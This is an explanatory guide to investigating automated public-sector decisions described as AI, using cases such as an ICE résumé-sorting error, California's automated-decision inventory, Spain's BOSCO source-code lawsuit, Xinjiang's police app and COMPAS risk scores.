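# Simple Rules Called AI: Finding What Made a Decision and Who Answers for It

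## What it means to say that AI made a decision

Governments and companies use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a job interview, a loan or a visit from the police. When such a decision goes wrong, or when someone wants to promote it as modern, people often say that artificial intelligence (AI) made it. Sometimes they mean a program whose scoring rule was derived from thousands of past cases, but they also say it of a points total on a form, a search that found a matching name, or an official's order that a computer carried out. An investigator who takes the phrase literally can spend months looking for the wrong thing.

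### The résumé screener at ICE

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had orders to hire 10,000 officers by the end of 2025. Recruits who had already worked in law enforcement took four weeks of training online, and everyone else had to spend eight weeks at a federal academy in Georgia. In January 2026 NBC News reported, citing two anonymous officials, that a tool for sorting résumés had put the wrong people on the online course. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, which relayed the report, said the tool sent everyone with the word "officer" in their résumé to the online course, including people who had only written that they hoped to become an ICE officer. A past job as a "compliance officer" was enough, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie’s Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error*. ICE noticed the error in mid-fall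 2025, more than a month into the hiring drive, and began checking résumés by hand.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which ICE belongs to, confirmed part of this account, including the sorting error. A spokesperson told The Daily Beast that a technological "snag" had affected 200 of some 12,000 hires, that the 200 had since reported to the academy for full training, and that nobody had taken up enforcement duties without it. The anonymous officials did not know how many recruits had missed training or how many of those had gone out to make arrests. They also said the tool had marked most new applicants as experienced officers. That figure is not directly comparable with the department's 200, because it includes all applicants marked as experienced, rightly or wrongly, while the 200 were people hired and then placed wrongly.

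Whether the sorting tool was AI is much less certain. A simple keyword search, which any word processor can run, would catch every résumé that contains "officer". A modern language model, software that reads and produces text, would usually tell a bank's compliance officer from a police officer, though a careless instruction could make it lump them together. But FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the department's public inventory of AI systems included an ICE "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool" that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score candidates. The inventory gave its start date as January 2026, months after the error, and FedScoop could not establish whether it was the tool that sorted the résumés.

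The dates in that inventory may be unreliable. DHS revised it in July 2026, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the new version gave a start date of June 2025 for an ICE translation tool that the January version had listed as "pre-deployment". The revision also listed the résumé screener as retired. Until someone produces the code or the instructions from autumn 2025, we can't tell from the public record whether the screener used a one-word rule or a language model that behaved like one.

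### Rules, proxies, models and advice

In an invented example, a town has money to insulate some homes before winter, and a thousand households apply. The town wants to help the people most likely to fall ill from the cold. A clerk writes a rule that gives a household 2 points for a house built before 1950, 1 point for a resident over 70, and 1 point for a child under five. Any household with 3 points or more gets a grant. This is a heuristic, a simple rule of thumb that people write themselves.

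The town does not know how cold each house gets, so the clerk uses the year of construction. The year is a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what the decision should depend on. A 1930 house gets 2 points even if the owner has fully renovated it, while a 1995 flat with a broken boiler gets none. At ICE, according to the officials, the word "officer" was a proxy for a career in law enforcement. Such a rule would let in a compliance officer and miss a former state trooper who never used the word.

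Now the town hires an analyst. She takes the records of 5,000 households that applied in past winters, notes which ones had a member go to hospital with a chest illness, and runs a program that searches for the weights that best separate those households from the rest. It returns 0.3 for an old house, 1.6 for a resident over 70 and 1.1 for a small child. This is a machine-learning model, a program whose scoring rule comes from fitting it to data. Households that score 1.5 or above get a grant. Real models usually use far more facts and combine them in more complicated ways, but even this simple one can give a different result from the clerk's rule. A family with a toddler in an old house gets 3 points and a grant under the clerk's rule, but 1.4 points and a refusal under the model. An applicant who saw only the refusal letter could not tell which method had produced the decision.

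The analyst's model depends on people's choices. She chose the data, which leaves out families who never applied in past winters. She also chose the target, the outcome that the score should predict. Her target, hospital visits, is only a proxy, because it misses a person who coughs through the winter at home. Somebody also chose the threshold, the score at which the town acts. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.4 would get the toddler's family its insulation without any change to the model. Often the town sets the threshold by working out how many homes it can afford to insulate. The clerk made the same choices less formally when deciding what to ask on the form, what to count as need, and whether to use 3 points or 2.

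So far the computer's answer has been final. Suppose instead the score goes to a housing officer, who signs the grant or the refusal. The software is now a decision-support system, which recommends, ranks or flags while a person formally decides. The term describes a system's role, so it covers the clerk's points as well as the analyst's model. Using a system in this role means choosing whether the officer sees the whole file or only the score, and whether the officer must give a written reason for overruling the score but not for following it.

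The officer's part is human review, the step at which a person may accept, change or reject what the system recommends. An organization chart doesn't show how much that step matters. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the US government. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) told agencies that the inquiry is "functional, not formal", meaning that they should identify what actually supplied the justification for a decision. If an official reads the application, weighs it against the requirements and could defend the result from the documents alone, the AI output only informed the decision. If officials in practice approve the output without opening the file, it is a principal basis for the decision, whatever the written procedure. Kupor wrote the memo to get agencies to use more AI, and letting each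 agency judge its own systems makes it a weaker safeguard, but its test is a good one for outsiders to use.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, even when evidence suggests the system is wrong. A clerk shows this bias by accepting the label "law enforcement" on a résumé that lists only bank compliance jobs, or by overlooking a former trooper because the system didn't label that résumé.

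An investigator looks for the decision logic, which is the full set of data, rules, cut-offs and human steps that turns a case into an outcome. At ICE, this includes the sorting tool, the two training tracks, the choice to let a mark on a résumé assign a recruit to one of them, and any checking, or lack of it, before the recruit reported to a field office.

### Three mistakes about the AI label

The "AI label" means any description of a system as artificial intelligence, accurate or not, no matter who applies it. People make three kinds of mistakes with this label, and the remedies differ.

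One mistake is to call a simple rule AI. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued debts to welfare recipients by averaging their income over the year, needed only division. An auditor misled by the label asks for training data and accuracy tests that don't exist, and doesn't read the rule, which anyone could read in a minute. If the officials were right that the ICE tool was a keyword match, the headlines about an "AI error" made the same mistake.

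Another mistake is to blame a real model for a human decision. Suppose GPT-4 did sort the recruits, and did it badly. People still decided what would happen to someone on the short track. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, examined that in a December 2026 report. In-person training for new recruits without police experience had fallen from 543 hours to 297.5. ABC News' *ICE loosened training standards for thousands of officers* (2026) quotes the inspector general's finding that the reductions "were dictated by the then-ICE Deputy Director", with strong support from Kristi Noem, then the secretary, and her adviser Corey Lewandowski.

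Officials had also cut the course for experienced recruits, to which the tool wrongly sent people. It went from 29 days in person to a virtual program with unlimited retakes, according to MPR News' *Trump’s ICE hiring surge came with steep cuts to officer training* (2026). The vast majority finished in under ten days, and five recruits finished in under two hours; one needed 32 attempts to pass. ICE did not challenge the findings. Recruits sent to this course by mistake missed as much training as they did because officials had cut it so heavily, and a perfect résumé screener would not have restored that training for the recruits who belonged there.

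The opposite mistake is to call a real model "just a database". In the July inventory, DHS lowered the risk rating of a tool named the Consular Consolidated Database. FedScoop reports that the department described the tool as an advanced search function for visa applicants' data and said it is not a principal basis for any decision. But the tool also uses facial recognition to detect fraud. Searching for a face differs from looking up a name, because a fitted model turns each photograph into numbers and returns the nearest matches, and somebody has to set how close a match must be. DHS did list the tool as AI, but the modest description still had a practical effect, since a tool with the lower rating is exempt from the full requirements for testing, monitoring and appeals. The department may be right if visa officers do decide from their own reading of the file. There is a harsher dispute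 of the same kind over Lavender, which reporters described as a machine-learning system for marking suspected militants in Gaza and Israel's army described as a database.

### Three questions to ask of every case

Who applied the AI label, and when? What logic produced the outcome? Did anyone escape scrutiny or blame as a result?

Both officials and news outlets applied the label "AI" to résumé screening at ICE. Dustin Goetz, the agency's chief information officer, boasted in a talk looking ahead to 2026 that AI had helped his office get through a huge pile of résumés in three or four days and saved about two years of labor, with a human validating the results. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported his remarks in an article about hiring technical staff, but did not connect his system to the one that missorted recruits. The anonymous officials then used the label to explain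 a failure ("They were using AI to scan resumes"), and news outlets put it in their headlines. In the words The Daily Beast quotes, the department mentions a snag but not AI.

The second question, about the logic, stays open for the reasons given above.

In February 2026, 28 members of Congress from the New Democrat Coalition (2026) wrote to Noem and the heads of ICE and the border agency about how agents were trained. They cited "an error with ICE's AI tool" among several reported shortcuts, but none of their 21 numbered questions, which covered the length of training, the use of force, warrants, masks and much else, was about the tool. The AI error did not distract them from the officials in charge of training, and the inspector general later traced the cuts to training to a particular office. But the members did not ask who wrote the sorting rule, who tested it, or who let it assign recruits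 without a second look, and press accounts of the error do not name those people either. We can't conclude that the AI label caused this silence, because a botched spreadsheet formula might have attracted just as little curiosity.

Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. ICE could stop using a résumé screener, but only a person or an office could answer a letter from Congress about what the screener did.

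Records can establish who applied a label and what logic ran. Speeches, press statements, contracts and inventories are dated. Code, settings and lists of who went to which course show how the sorting worked, and Kupor tells agencies to keep every hiring action documented and auditable. The records may be poor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, once found most agencies' AI inventories incomplete or inaccurate, according to FedScoop. Even when a log is missing, though, an investigator knows what to ask for.

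It is harder to establish what an official intended by saying that the AI did it. He may believe it, be repeating a vendor's brochure, or be using the nearest shorthand. He may also be hiding his own part behind the machine, which philosophers call agency laundering. The sentence in the transcript reads the same in every case, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as a message in which colleagues agree on the excuse. The inspector general had access to ICE's staff and files and learned who had dictated the training cuts, but still could not identify "any clear decision-making rationale for the changes", and there had never been written guidance. The cuts were a major policy that ICE officials defended in public. The motive behind one word in a press statement will usually be harder to recover, and an investigator without direct evidence of it should leave it out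 of the findings.

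## Finding out whether the system is AI

Six kinds of document can show what sort of system made a decision. An organization may have only some of them and will release some more readily than others, so it is best to ask for each by name.

| Document | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, the description programmers work from | Which rule the organization meant to apply, and to which facts | That the running program follows the rule |
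| Contract | Who built the system, who owns the code, and whether the buyer may inspect it | What the vendor actually delivered |
| Source code, the program as people wrote it, with its settings | Which rule ran, down to the threshold | Where the numbers in it came from |
| Change log | Which version ran on the day of the decision, and who altered it | Why they altered it, unless they wrote that down |
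| Training records | That somebody fitted a model, to which past cases and for what target | That staff ever used the model |
| User manual | What staff saw on the screen and what their managers told them to do with it | What staff did |

Missing training records don't prove there was no model. If an agency rents a language model from OpenAI, OpenAI has the training records, and the agency has the prompt, which contains its written instructions to the model. California's cannabis regulator is developing such a tool to judge whether packaging appeals to children. Its prompt refers directly to the regulations, so anyone who obtains it can check how the regulator presented the law to the model.

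### Sorting the system

An investigator who has the documents can follow one person's case through the system and ask these questions at every step that affected the outcome.

1. Did the program only look something up? Retrieving a record, or checking whether two entries are identical, is a database query. If the program accepts near matches, find out how it measures nearness, because a fitted model may do that part.
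2. Did a person write the condition and choose the numbers in it? Then the step is a written rule. A regulation or memo that contains the same numbers and predates the code is good evidence.
3. Did a program calculate the numbers from past cases? Then the step is a fitted model.
4. Do different steps get different answers? Then the system is a mixture, and the findings should describe each step separately.

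A rule's appearance can mislead people about how it was made. The analyst in the insulation example could round her weights of 0.3, 1.6 and 1.1 to 0, 2 and 1 and print them on a form, and nobody reading it would guess that a program had fitted them to hospital visits.

Parole discharge decisions in California combine a written rule, a parole agent's judgment and probably a statistical model. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), a calculation on a discharge form combines scores for a parolee's housing, work, compliance with conditions and other factors, then recommends either discharging the parolee or keeping them on parole. One input is the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA), a score from 1 to 5 that predicts a new felony arrest within three years from age, gender and criminal record. If researchers fitted the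 CSRA to the records of people released earlier, as they usually do with such scores, the form is a written rule that uses a model's output as an input. The parole agent can override the recommendation but must justify doing so in writing.

### What European law counts as AI

Whether the law treats a system as AI is a separate question, and it determines which legal duties apply. Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Outputs may be forecasts, text, images, advice or decisions, as long as they can affect something outside the system.

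The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, which the European Commission published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July, split this sentence into seven elements. Most of them exclude very little. All software runs on a machine, and the word "may" makes adaptation optional. Autonomy requires only that the system produce some output that nobody specified exactly in advance. So whether a system counts as AI depends almost entirely on whether it infers. Recital 12, an explanatory passage of the Act, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

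The guidelines exclude several kinds of software from the definition of an AI system. They exclude basic data processing, such as filtering a database or averaging a survey, and classical heuristics, such as the Commission's example of a chess program that rates positions by a formula its programmers wrote. They also exclude simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average, even where it technically counts as machine learning.

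The definition's limits are less clear than the examples suggest. Early medical diagnosis programs count as AI, even though doctors supplied all their rules, because the programs reason from those rules to a conclusion about a new patient. The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI, yet the chess program it excludes works by searching through possible moves. A passage on linear and logistic regression, the standard ways of fitting weights like the insulation analyst's, is even harder to apply. It excludes systems that speed up or approximate such established methods, and a town's lawyer could try to extend this exclusion to an ordinary regression that scores households. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained at once in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only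 the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

Some cases are still easy to classify. Suppose a European border agency had sorted its recruits by the rule that the anonymous officials described at ICE, sending everyone with "officer" in their résumé to the short course. The Commission's example of basic data processing is a command to "find all customers who purchased a specific product in the last month", and finding all recruits who typed a specific word is the same operation. The AI Act would not apply, even if newspapers called the result an AI error. If the agency had instead asked GPT-4 to pick out the experienced officers, the recruits could have missed the same training, but the agency would have been using an AI system in employment, one of the areas the Act treats as high-risk.

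The Act's high-risk duties are not yet in force. The Act itself became law on 1 August 2024, and its definition and first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Data Protection Report (2025), a legal blog, gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Until the December 2027 date, anyone investigating a European benefits decision has to rely on other law, including data-protection limits on automated decisions.

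### How California counted none, then six

Some officials may call a system AI because they hope to look modern. Others can avoid a lot of explaining by not calling a system AI, as California's attempt to list its systems shows.

California Government Code *Section 11546.45.5* (2024), which began as a 2023 law known as AB 302, requires the state's Department of Technology to report every year on "high-risk automated decision systems". A system counts if it derives from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, and produces a simplified output, such as a score, that helps or replaces a person's judgment in a decision with serious effects, for example on someone's job, housing or liberty. The law explicitly excludes calculators, databases and compilations of data. The report must give details only for systems that agencies identify: the decision, the alternatives, the personal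 data and any safeguards, including ways to contest the result.

For the first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (January 2025), the California Department of Technology surveyed 204 agencies. None of the 198 that answered reported a high-risk system.

Reporters at CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit news organization, knew of systems that seemed to qualify. The corrections department gave most prisoners a score for their risk of reoffending, and one of its tools was COMPAS, a commercial assessment program. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had paused 1.1 million claims over the 2020 holidays after software from Thomson Reuters scored claimants for fraud. A state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The survey covered only the previous year, so the 2020 episode does not prove that the employment department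 answered wrongly, and the department refused to say whether it still used the software. Legislative staff had also estimated that assessing the state's consequential algorithms under a separate bill would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with the state having none.

The report's count of zero came from what agencies reported about themselves. "I only know what they report back up to us," the state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters, adding that agencies were responsible for interpreting the law. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* refers agencies that need help reading the statute to their own lawyers. Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, requested the data behind the report and received one spreadsheet with a column headed "Is ADS used" and the word "no" beside every agency,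 as they recount in CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026).

In June 2026 the second report listed six systems in use. Three belonged to the corrections department: the CSRA, the parole system that contains the discharge form, and COMPAS, which guides prisoners' rehabilitation plans. California State University reported Proctorio, which flags suspicious behavior during remote exams, and Turnitin's detector of AI-written essays. The employment department reported the Thomson Reuters fraud software. The report also covered the cannabis tool and a customized GPT for reviewing job applications, which the university had tried and dropped.

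The legal definitions of an automated decision system and of high risk had not changed between the two reports. Some of the software wasn't new either. The state had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to CalMatters (2026). The technology department attributed the different results to a more thorough evaluation of the agencies' answers, including meetings. But by its own account, it held those meetings with agencies that had already reported a system, so they could take a system off the list but not find one that an agency had never mentioned. Four agencies had changed their answers, and the report doesn't explain why. Critical press coverage between the two surveys may have contributed, though no published document shows that it did.

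The meetings led six agencies to withdraw seven entries, and the department agreed every time. The rationale in all seven cases was that the system does not materially affect any natural person. That is plausible for the transportation department's two traffic-research tools and for a cybersecurity monitor at the stem-cell agency. The finance department used the same reasoning for software that analyzes bills. The state science museum added that it had switched off the automated features of its system, an Avigilon control center.

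The other two withdrawals depended partly on which techniques the systems used. The Department of Rehabilitation reported a system called "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling", then decided that it held only "compilations of data", which the law excludes. Data analytics and statistical modeling are both on the law's list of covered techniques. The name may overstate what the software does, but a specification would settle that faster than a three-sentence rationale. The health-care access department withdrew its funding portal because the portal uses no machine learning, statistical modeling, AI or data analytics "in determining eligibility". If the portal applies a written rule to decide who is eligible, that reading of the law is probably correct. It also means that an agency can use a rule to reject applicants without ever listing it in the inventory. The corrections department,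 by contrast, listed a calculation on a parole form.

One of the technology department's screening questions gave agencies more room to leave systems off the list. It asked whether staff used a simple output to make an immediate decision or a more complex output as part of a wider review. The statute covers systems that merely "assist" a decision, so using a score as part of a wider review should not by itself exempt it from the list.

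The corrections department's inventory entry for the CSRA includes facts that an earlier "no" had kept out. A score of 5 bars a prisoner from the community reentry programs and brings "High Control" supervision on parole. A prisoner who disputes an automated score can't get the department to change it and has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. In 2025 the department didn't have to include any of this in the report to legislators. There is no evidence that it meant to hide the information, and the state had left each agency to interpret the law.

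The second list has gaps too. It omits two systems that Copeland and Glaberson name: an assessment that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and a model that predicts the "risk" of patients on Medi-Cal, the state's public health insurance. The law exempts the courts, the legislature and the University of California, and agencies that fail to report face no penalty.

### BOSCO and the fight over source code

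Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. Electricity companies check who qualifies with BOSCO, a program that belongs to the ministry for ecological transition. Its programmers turned the conditions in the regulations into code, and it looks up applicants' details in connected government databases. By the sorting questions above, BOSCO combines a written rule with database queries. It probably falls outside the AI Act's definition, and an auditor needs proof that the code matches the regulations rather than training data.

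Getting that proof took seven years, as Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) recounts in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). In September 2018 Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for the technical specification, the test results, the source code and anything else that would explain how BOSCO worked. The ministry did not reply, so Civio complained to the national transparency council, which in February 2019 ordered the ministry to release everything except the source code. The ministry handed over a functional analysis, which describes what the program does and how, and a set of test cases, which lists the situations an applicant might be in and the response to each.

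In *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio says it found serious errors in BOSCO in 2019. BOSCO was refusing the discount to eligible widows and demanding a form of consent from large families that the regulations did not require. Civio wanted the code so it could check for more mistakes.

Two courts refused. The first, in 2021, reasoned that the functional analysis and the test cases already showed how the system worked and that it worked correctly, so Civio had no basis for alleging errors. It added that a public body, not a program, issues the decision, and that anyone refused can challenge it. This reasoning is weak because a specification records what programmers were supposed to build. If one of them mistypes a condition, the program can wrongly refuse widows even though the specification is correct. An individual appeal may correct one refusal, but it does little for widows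 who don't appeal because they assume the computer was right.

The courts also accepted a security objection. Government experts warned that an attacker could study the code for undiscovered flaws and use them to reach tax data or records of disability and gender violence. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) reports another warning, that intruders might mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers.

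On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo ruled for Civio. It could not reopen the factual finding that disclosure increases risk, but it rejected the conclusion the lower courts had drawn from it. They had never weighed the risk against the public interest in checking the program. The experts had described a risk that comes with releasing any source code, so treating it as sufficient reason to refuse would end all access to code. The code contained no applicants' data, and outside readers might spot flaws early. Spain had also published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. The judges noted that no independent authority existed to check that such programs worked properly.

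The ministry also objected on intellectual property grounds. The judges accepted that the state owned BOSCO but gave this little weight, because copyright exists largely to reward creators and let them recover their investment, while officials had built this program under a legal mandate to serve the public. A ban on sharing the code, or a signed promise to use it only for checking, could limit any damage.

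The ruling is persuasive for a program like BOSCO, whose rule is already public law, because nobody can cheat by learning that widows qualify. Fraud detection is a harder case. California's employment department told CalMatters that it kept its methods confidential so as not to help criminals, and a fraudster who knew the threshold could stay just under it. That justifies keeping the threshold from the public, but not from an auditor or a judge. It also doesn't justify refusing to say whether the software exists, as the department showed when it listed the software in the 2026 inventory.

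A private vendor also has a better claim to secrecy than the Spanish state did, because its income depends on selling its product. An investigator facing one should first check the contract for a right of inspection, and can also offer the conditions the Spanish judges suggested. Making a narrower request early also helps. As a fallback, Civio asked to see only the part of the code that decides who gets the discount, which would leave out much of what worries security staff. The first court refused to consider this because Civio had raised it too late.

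### Technique or effect

The portal that California left out and the program that Spain fought to keep closed both use rules written by people to decide who gets public money. Whether a law covers them depends on whether it defines the systems it regulates by their technique or by their effect.

Whether a definition covers a written rule can depend on one word. California's law covers a computational process "derived from" machine learning and the other listed techniques. An earlier bill, in a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covered "a computational process, including one derived from machine learning". The word "including" makes machine learning only an example, so a written rule can count too. Aspen Digital has collected a similar definition, which covers any computational process that makes a decision or facilitates a human one. That definition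 would cover BOSCO and a search for the word "officer" that decides who gets trained.

Serious arguments support the narrower approach. Fitted models have problems that written rules mostly lack. A fitted model may follow a rule that nobody can state, and it can fail when the people it scores stop resembling the people in its data. Finding such faults takes statisticians and money, and a law that required the same inspection of every government spreadsheet would waste both. Companies also want to know whether the law will apply to a system before they build it.

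Losing a benefit does a person the same harm whether the program was simple or complex. Defining AI by technique also rewards an agency for describing its software modestly, or for choosing a crude rule over a model that might have made fewer mistakes. An agency can try to escape a definition based on effect too, by arguing that its system affects nobody in particular, as agencies did in all seven Californian withdrawals. But an outsider can test that claim without seeing the code, by finding one person whose application the system refused.

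It would be better to decide which systems an agency must disclose and explain based on their effects, and to choose the tests for each system based on its technique. A written rule would then need to be compared with the law it is supposed to apply. A fitted model would need the same comparison, plus an examination of its data and errors.

Copeland and Glaberson would object that this still concedes too much. In their view, disclosure laws allow agencies to automate such decisions and entrench the practice by building a bureaucracy around it. California's first report supports their complaint about unchecked self-reporting, though the CSRA entry in the second gave critics of that score something specific to challenge. Limits on use have fared no better so far. In May 2026, California legislators blocked a bill that would have stopped state employees from basing a decision solely on an automated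 system.

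## Recovering the rule behind a police or court risk score

To explain why one defendant got a risk score of 8 and another got a 3, an investigator has to recover the system's decision logic, or as much of it as the records allow. Knowing that the scores come from a fitted model isn't enough. She can read the code, change the inputs one at a time and see how the score changes, or fit a simple rule to past outputs. Which of these she can do usually depends on what access she can get.

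### Code, tests and surrogates

Reading the code is the most certain way to find the rule. Getting access to it often takes the owner's consent or a long lawsuit, as with BOSCO in Spain, but anyone who has a copy of a phone app can examine that app's code. The app may only display a result calculated on a remote server, though, in which case its code won't be enough.

Testing inputs requires a working copy of the system, or permission to submit invented cases. The investigator enters a case, notes the answer, changes one fact and enters it again. What she learns can depend on the starting case. The clerk's rule for insulation grants gives 2 points for an old house and 1 each for an old resident and a small child, with a grant at 3. If she starts with a family that has an old house and a toddler, adding a grandmother changes nothing, because 4 points earn the same grant as 3. She might conclude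 that the rule gives no points for an old resident. If she starts with an old house and no toddler, adding the grandmother turns a refusal into a grant. So it is best to start close to the threshold, and to change facts in pairs as well as singly. If a language model does the scoring, the same case may get different answers on different runs, so she has to repeat each test.

Sometimes she can do neither but can get records of past decisions. She can then build a surrogate model, a simple rule that reproduces the outputs of a system she can't read. She collects the inputs and outputs of past cases, finds a rule that fits some of them, and tests it on the rest, because it is easy to adjust a rule until it fits the cases it came from.

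### How close is close enough

Suppose a police system flags 100 people out of 1,000, and an investigator suspects it flags anyone with three or more arrests. She applies that rule to the same 1,000 people. The rule flags 80 of the 100 people the system flagged, and 20 others.

| | Rule flags | Rule does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| System does not flag | 20 | 880 | 900 |
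| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The rule and the system agree about 960 people, or 96%. High agreement is easy to get when a system flags few people. A rule that flagged nobody would agree with this system about the 900 people the system didn't flag, or 90%, without explaining why it flagged the others.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. The system and the rule each flag 10% of people. If they did so independently, both would flag 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and neither would flag 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time. The actual 96% is 14 points better than chance, out of a possible 18:

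kappa = (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.78

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The rule that flags nobody gets 0, because its 90% agreement is exactly what chance predicts.

Kappa doesn't distinguish people her rule misses from people it wrongly flags, so she should report the two errors separately. Her rule misses 20 of the 100 people the system flagged (20%) and flags 20 of the 900 it didn't (about 2%). She should then read those 40 files. If the 20 people her rule missed are all under 21, the system probably takes age into account. If the 20 extra people all had old arrests, the system may count only recent ones. If the files have nothing in common, she should look for errors in the data or for an officer who changed the results by hand.

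### The police app in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities have held up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps. Officials there use a phone app to get names to investigate from a police data system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains how the organization obtained a copy of the app and had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineer it. They had no password, so they never logged in, and they did not connect to the police servers. They rebuilt many of the app's screens and read the source code for the rest. A person who knew the app recognized the screenshots.

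The code contained a list of 36 "person types" for officials to watch. Some types were based on religion, such as people who had gone on the hajj without state permission. Others covered people who seldom used their front door, had given up their smartphones, or had more children than the law allowed. A separate list named 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp and Skype.

The app also showed what could trigger an investigation. The platform alerted an officer when it lost track of someone's phone or identity card, when a household used an "unusual" amount of electricity, or when the person buying fuel for a car was not its registered owner. It had categories for the relatives of people who had been abroad for more than 30 days, half a year or a year. The officer then chose an explanation from a menu, such as renovation work for unusual electricity use, and recorded whether the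 person seemed suspicious. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the system appeared to work by simple "if a, then b" conditions. One exception was face recognition, which requires a fitted model. The app used Face++, a commercial product, to compare people with their identity photographs.

Human Rights Watch could not examine the central server. The app passed on alerts about unusual electricity use without showing how the platform decided what was unusual, or whether a person or a program had set the threshold. Human Rights Watch also could not tell how the platform identified people for a crackdown on phone content, which was code-named "913", or to what extent the server used more complex analysis.

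The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times. The same committee's *Bulletin No. 2* (2017), also leaked, reports 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. An ordinary database query could have produced either list, though two bulletins are too little evidence to rule out more elaborate methods elsewhere.

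The Chinese authorities advertised the technology as "sophisticated" and "predictive". *China Cables*, an outside account of the leak, says the platform "uses artificial intelligence" to select whole categories of residents. But apart from face recognition, little of what Human Rights Watch recovered from the app needed AI.

Officials decided what happened to the people the platform flagged. *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), another leaked document, reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. After checks, officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*.

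Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The entry for one woman says the platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" and records four calls from a foreign number, timed to the second. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister. Other entries give reasons that are harder to turn into code, such as being generally untrustworthy, and one man went to a camp for not paying rent on his land.

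An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that every locality had arrest quotas, "and so we began to arrest people randomly". Later, he and his colleagues had too many alerts to check properly, so they asked leading questions that let people off. The quotas and the leading questions both affected the decisions, and nobody could have found either by studying the app.

Maya Wang, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, called predictive policing platforms a "pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for repression. The technology may well have disguised the repression from outsiders, but the leaked bulletins don't show officials using it to hide from one another who was in charge. Bulletins 2 and 9 both carry a handwritten order, under the name of the region's security chief, Zhu Hailun, for local party secretaries to arrange examinations.

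### COMPAS and the rule with two inputs

California uses COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, in its prisons, and other American states use it to inform decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The program calculates a raw score, then ranks it against a local population, so the same answers can produce different scores in different places. The developer, Northpointe (now trading as equivant), treats the full calculation as a trade secret.

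In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid examined how much information it takes to match the accuracy of COMPAS. They used records that the news organization ProPublica had published on 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They fitted a logistic regression to seven facts about each person: age, sex, the current charge, its severity, and three counts of past offenses. It predicted whether a person would be arrested again within two years with 66.6% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* notes that a version using only age and the total number of previous convictions was almost exactly as accurate.

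Dressel and Farid also recruited 400 people online. Each read 50 short descriptions of defendants, and their predictions of who would reoffend were about as accurate as the software's. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated that experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and found accuracies of 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own regression.

The developer, equivant, objected within days. Dressel and Farid had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, but the company's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of these assess a defendant's needs, such as treatment, and that the risk score uses six. The company also suspected that the two researchers had tested their small rule on the data they built it from. They had in fact tested it on people left out of the fitting. The complaint that nobody had checked the rule elsewhere was fair, because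 all of these people came from the same county. That the small rule matched COMPAS's accuracy was, for equivant, further confirmation that COMPAS worked.

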